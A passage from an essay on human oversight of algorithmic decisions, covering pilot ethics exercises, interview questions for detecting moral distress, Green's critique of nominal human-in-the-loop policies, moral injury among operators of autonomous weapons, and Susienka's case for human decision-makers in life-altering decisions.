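|---|---|---|
| 13 staff of a digital services company in Milan | 4 hours | An assistant the company was building to search its internal documents |
| 20 people at an AI ethics workshop in Germany | 90 minutes | A fictional university's AI tutor |
| 15 students at a German university | 90 minutes | A chatbot giving study, career and emotional support |

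Only the company pilot produced ratings. On a five-point scale, staff gave an average of 4.8 for both comfort and usefulness, and 4.2 for how far the exercise stimulated ethical reflection. All fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. They worried that the assistant might make colleagues less inclined to talk to one another, and they recommended a multidisciplinary committee to monitor its quality. The company used a report of the results to develop the assistant further.

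At the workshop, participants often fell back on stock phrases such as "checking for bias" and "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect that the participants were less personally engaged because the tutor was fictional. The students wrote more often in the first person. One said they would have focused on sustainability if they had worked alone, but the group focused on data privacy.

These results show that people will take such an exercise seriously, especially when it concerns a tool they will have to live with, but not that it improves oversight. None of the pilots had a comparison group or measured whether participants later caught more errors, and the participants were not working as overseers. Crafa and Scantamburlo moderated the sessions themselves, which may have encouraged polite ratings. They also say that moral exercises need to be practiced regularly to have a real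 effect, but each group met for the exercise only once.

Some of the Milan staff felt that reading in turn gave everyone an equal voice, while others worried about mixing people from different levels of the hierarchy. One participant had hoped for an unfiltered conversation about how the company did business. This suggests a risk for nominal overseers, since a benefits official might leave such an exercise more aware of the harm in her files but still have to sign them. The exercise would be safer in an office whose managers had already agreed to act on the results.

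### Devitt's interview questions

An employer could try to detect these problems before anyone is harmed. Devitt proposes adding questions to the critical decision method, an established interview in which people go back over a decision they made. The new questions come under three headings:

- **Responsibility:** At what points did you feel responsible for the decision, and when did you stop?
- **Agency:** At what points did you feel free to apply your own considerations?
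- **Capability:** At what points did you feel you had the skills, knowledge and ability to decide?

For each heading, the interviewer also asks which features of the process affected the feeling. Devitt would combine the answers with existing tests of situational awareness, which measure how well someone understands what is happening. Militaries could do this before they deploy a system, while they can still change the design.

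Suppose officials in a benefits office review a recent cut to a claimant's payment step by step. One says she felt responsible throughout but stopped feeling free when the software locked the amount. She is at risk of moral distress, and the office knows which screen to change. A second official felt free to object but could not tell how the software had treated irregular earnings, so that official needs better information or training. A third never felt responsible because she thought the decision had been made before it reached her. She may already be disengaged.

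Asking about individual steps is better than a general survey of job satisfaction at locating the problem. But people may be wrong about their own power, as some participants in the drone experiment seem to have been, so the office should compare their answers with its records of what happened after officials rejected a decision. Interviewers would also need to ask about blame, since Devitt's questions could miss someone who feels betrayed.

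Officials will be less candid if their manager conducts the interview, so an outsider should do it. The questions are a proposal, and nobody appears to have shown that the answers predict missed errors or moral injury.

Sensors are another way to detect problems. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* discusses systems that estimate an operator's mental state from brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, then transfer work to the machine when the operator seems overloaded. It warns that employers might reuse the data to make decisions about promotion or discipline, and that models trained on typical operators might give wrong estimates for neurodivergent people. Sensors might detect exhaustion, but they would be a poor way to find out whether someone felt free to object.

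### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

If an employer will not pay for real oversight, abolishing the overseer's role may be better. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that keeping a person in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, challenged this approach in 2022, drawing on a survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms.

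Green first argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, often for practical reasons. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. He then argues that because the oversight does not work, requiring it gives people a false sense of security. Agencies can justify adopting faulty or controversial algorithms by pointing to the person who will check them, and both agencies and vendors can avoid accountability for the harm.

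If ProPublica's account is right, the Cigna doctors are an example of the danger, although they worked for a private insurer. Without their signatures, Cigna would have had to defend the algorithm itself or pay doctors to read the files.

However, Green's argument does not justify removing every weak overseer. An official who catches only 6 of 20 errors still saves six people from a wrongful decision, and abolishing her job would remove that protection. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms applies best to roles that are already nominal, and it is too broad if it covers well-designed roles, such as those of the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial.

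Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. For example, a benefits office would have to show that its officials could catch planted errors in the time it intended to give them. An agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved its plan.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place. It would also spare people jobs whose main function is to take the blame. But a review before adoption cannot detect that one claimant's records have been mixed up with another's, so claimants would still need a way to reach someone who could correct the decision. An approval committee can also become a formality if it has too many systems to examine or no power to refuse them.

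### Would autonomous weapons spare soldiers?

Another argument for removing people is that the work harms them. Alexander quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as writing that if autonomous weapons did the killing, "fewer soldiers would presumably suffer from moral injury." Scharre calls this better from a purely utilitarian perspective, but also thinks somebody ought to bear the moral burden of war. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and consider it ethically imperative to use such weapons instead of soldiers, because this would minimise moral injury and other trauma.

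Alexander, a US Navy officer, replies that operators may remain morally "enmeshed" with a weapon that makes its own decisions. He starts from the philosopher Bruno Latour's view that a person and a tool working together form a new collective agent. A Marine cannot control a bullet after firing it but still feels responsible for where it lands. A commander likewise feels responsible for what Marines do after she sends them out, although she can't control each of them. The commander is the better comparison, because an autonomous weapon, like a Marine, selects its own targets. But she trained those Marines and knows them as people, so she might not feel the same about software. Alexander accepts that Latour's theory does not settle the matter.

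He then turns to bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan, who named their robots, mourned them with funeral-like rituals and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. This shows that soldiers can become attached to machines, but grief over a destroyed robot is very different from guilt about something the robot did.

Alexander's most convincing comparison builds on Williams's lorry driver. He imagines someone riding in their own self-driving car when it kills a pedestrian. The owner made no decision at the moment of the collision, but would probably feel some responsibility and regret. An operator who had launched an autonomous weapon might feel the same about a civilian it killed. Alexander adds that soldiers who feel detached at the time may judge their service differently years later.

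These arguments make it likely that some operators would be harmed, which is all Alexander claims. They do not refute Scharre's suggestion that fewer soldiers would be harmed, because one operator might replace dozens of soldiers, and the total could fall even if that operator suffered badly. Alexander's data come from drone crews, who still decide when to fire, and the studies he cites measured psychiatric symptoms and diagnoses rather than moral injury.

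The people who remain may still be at greater risk than the soldiers they replaced. Alexander quotes Galliott himself suggesting that operators may be morally injured if an autonomous system prevents them from overseeing lethal action justly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, which is mainly about disaster response, cites work by Molendijk and colleagues on similar risks. A constant flow of data can make operators feel in control until a sensor fails and leaves them powerless. They may feel remorse even though nobody broke a rule. If they come to doubt the system's criteria, they may also lose trust in the organisation that told them to use it.

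The argument for sparing soldiers is therefore much stronger if nobody has to watch the weapon work than if a soldier must watch every strike without being able to prevent one. Even removing the operator completely would have to be justified to the civilians in the area, whose lives matter more than an operator's peace of mind.

### Decisions that a person must own

The people affected by a decision may have a claim to a human decision-maker, even if software would decide just as well. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), makes this argument about judges, doctors and others who have special duties towards the people they decide about. It has four premises:

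1. Every person is entitled to recognition respect, which means being taken seriously as a moral equal simply because they are a human moral agent.
2. When someone with a duty of care or justice towards a person makes a life-altering decision about them, recognition respect requires a moral agent to bear its weight. That agent must understand what the decision means for this person's life, endorse it and take responsibility for it.
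3. AI cannot bear that weight, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share.
4. A correct result does not make up for the missing respect.

If all four are true, handing such a decision to AI wrongs the person even when human experts would have decided the same way. Susienka concludes that people have a right to have a human make some of these decisions, and that the public should deliberate about which ones.

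In this argument, the wrong occurs even if the AI makes no mistake, whereas the usual complaint is that nobody can be held accountable when it does. Susienka also thinks that people who stop making hard decisions lose some of their own dignity, because they no longer exercise the capacities that allow them to take responsibility for their society. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence on a particular defendant may start to question the law, but has less occasion to do so when reading out a sentence chosen by software.

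The premise that someone must bear the weight is the easiest to dispute. A patient who is denied a life-saving treatment may care far more about whether the denial was correct than about who made it. If software made fewer mistakes, insisting on human decisions would lead to some patients' deaths. Susienka allows for this to some extent. A society might decide that AI is its best option overall, and someone who had suffered from biased courts might reasonably prefer an AI judge. People can therefore waive the right, and other considerations can outweigh it.

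Doctors use survival rates to advise individual patients and would be negligent to ignore them, so Susienka goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A more defensible claim is that someone must consider how well the statistics fit a particular patient before acting on them.

Human decision-makers often fail the test too. A doctor who refuses a claim in 1.2 seconds has not understood what the refusal means for the patient. By the same argument, that refusal is wrong too, so employing a person is not enough to pass the test.

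Susienka doubts that a person could satisfy the argument by checking the AI's output and signing the decision. Psychological and organisational pressure makes overriding the AI unlikely, and the arrangement puts more distance between the decision-maker and the person affected. Whether a signature is enough seems to depend on what time and information the overseer lacks. An official who has only ten seconds and a reference number does not know whom a cut will hurt or how, so she cannot bear its weight, and her signature on the letter gives the person affected no recognition.

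An official who has time to read the whole file but no authority to change the result is a harder case. If she thinks the cut is right, she can sincerely endorse it and explain it to the claimant, who then receives something close to what Susienka asks for. If she thinks it is wrong, she has to present it as her own decision anyway, and the claimant receives a pretence of respect. Nominal oversight could therefore satisfy the argument, but only in cases where the official happens to agree with the software's result.

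Giving officials real authority would satisfy it more reliably, though the work would still cause some pain. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold." An office that accepted this would have to expect some distress among its officials and limit how many such decisions each one made. If the office could not give them real authority, it would be more honest to tell claimants that software had made the decision and to name a senior person who would answer for it.
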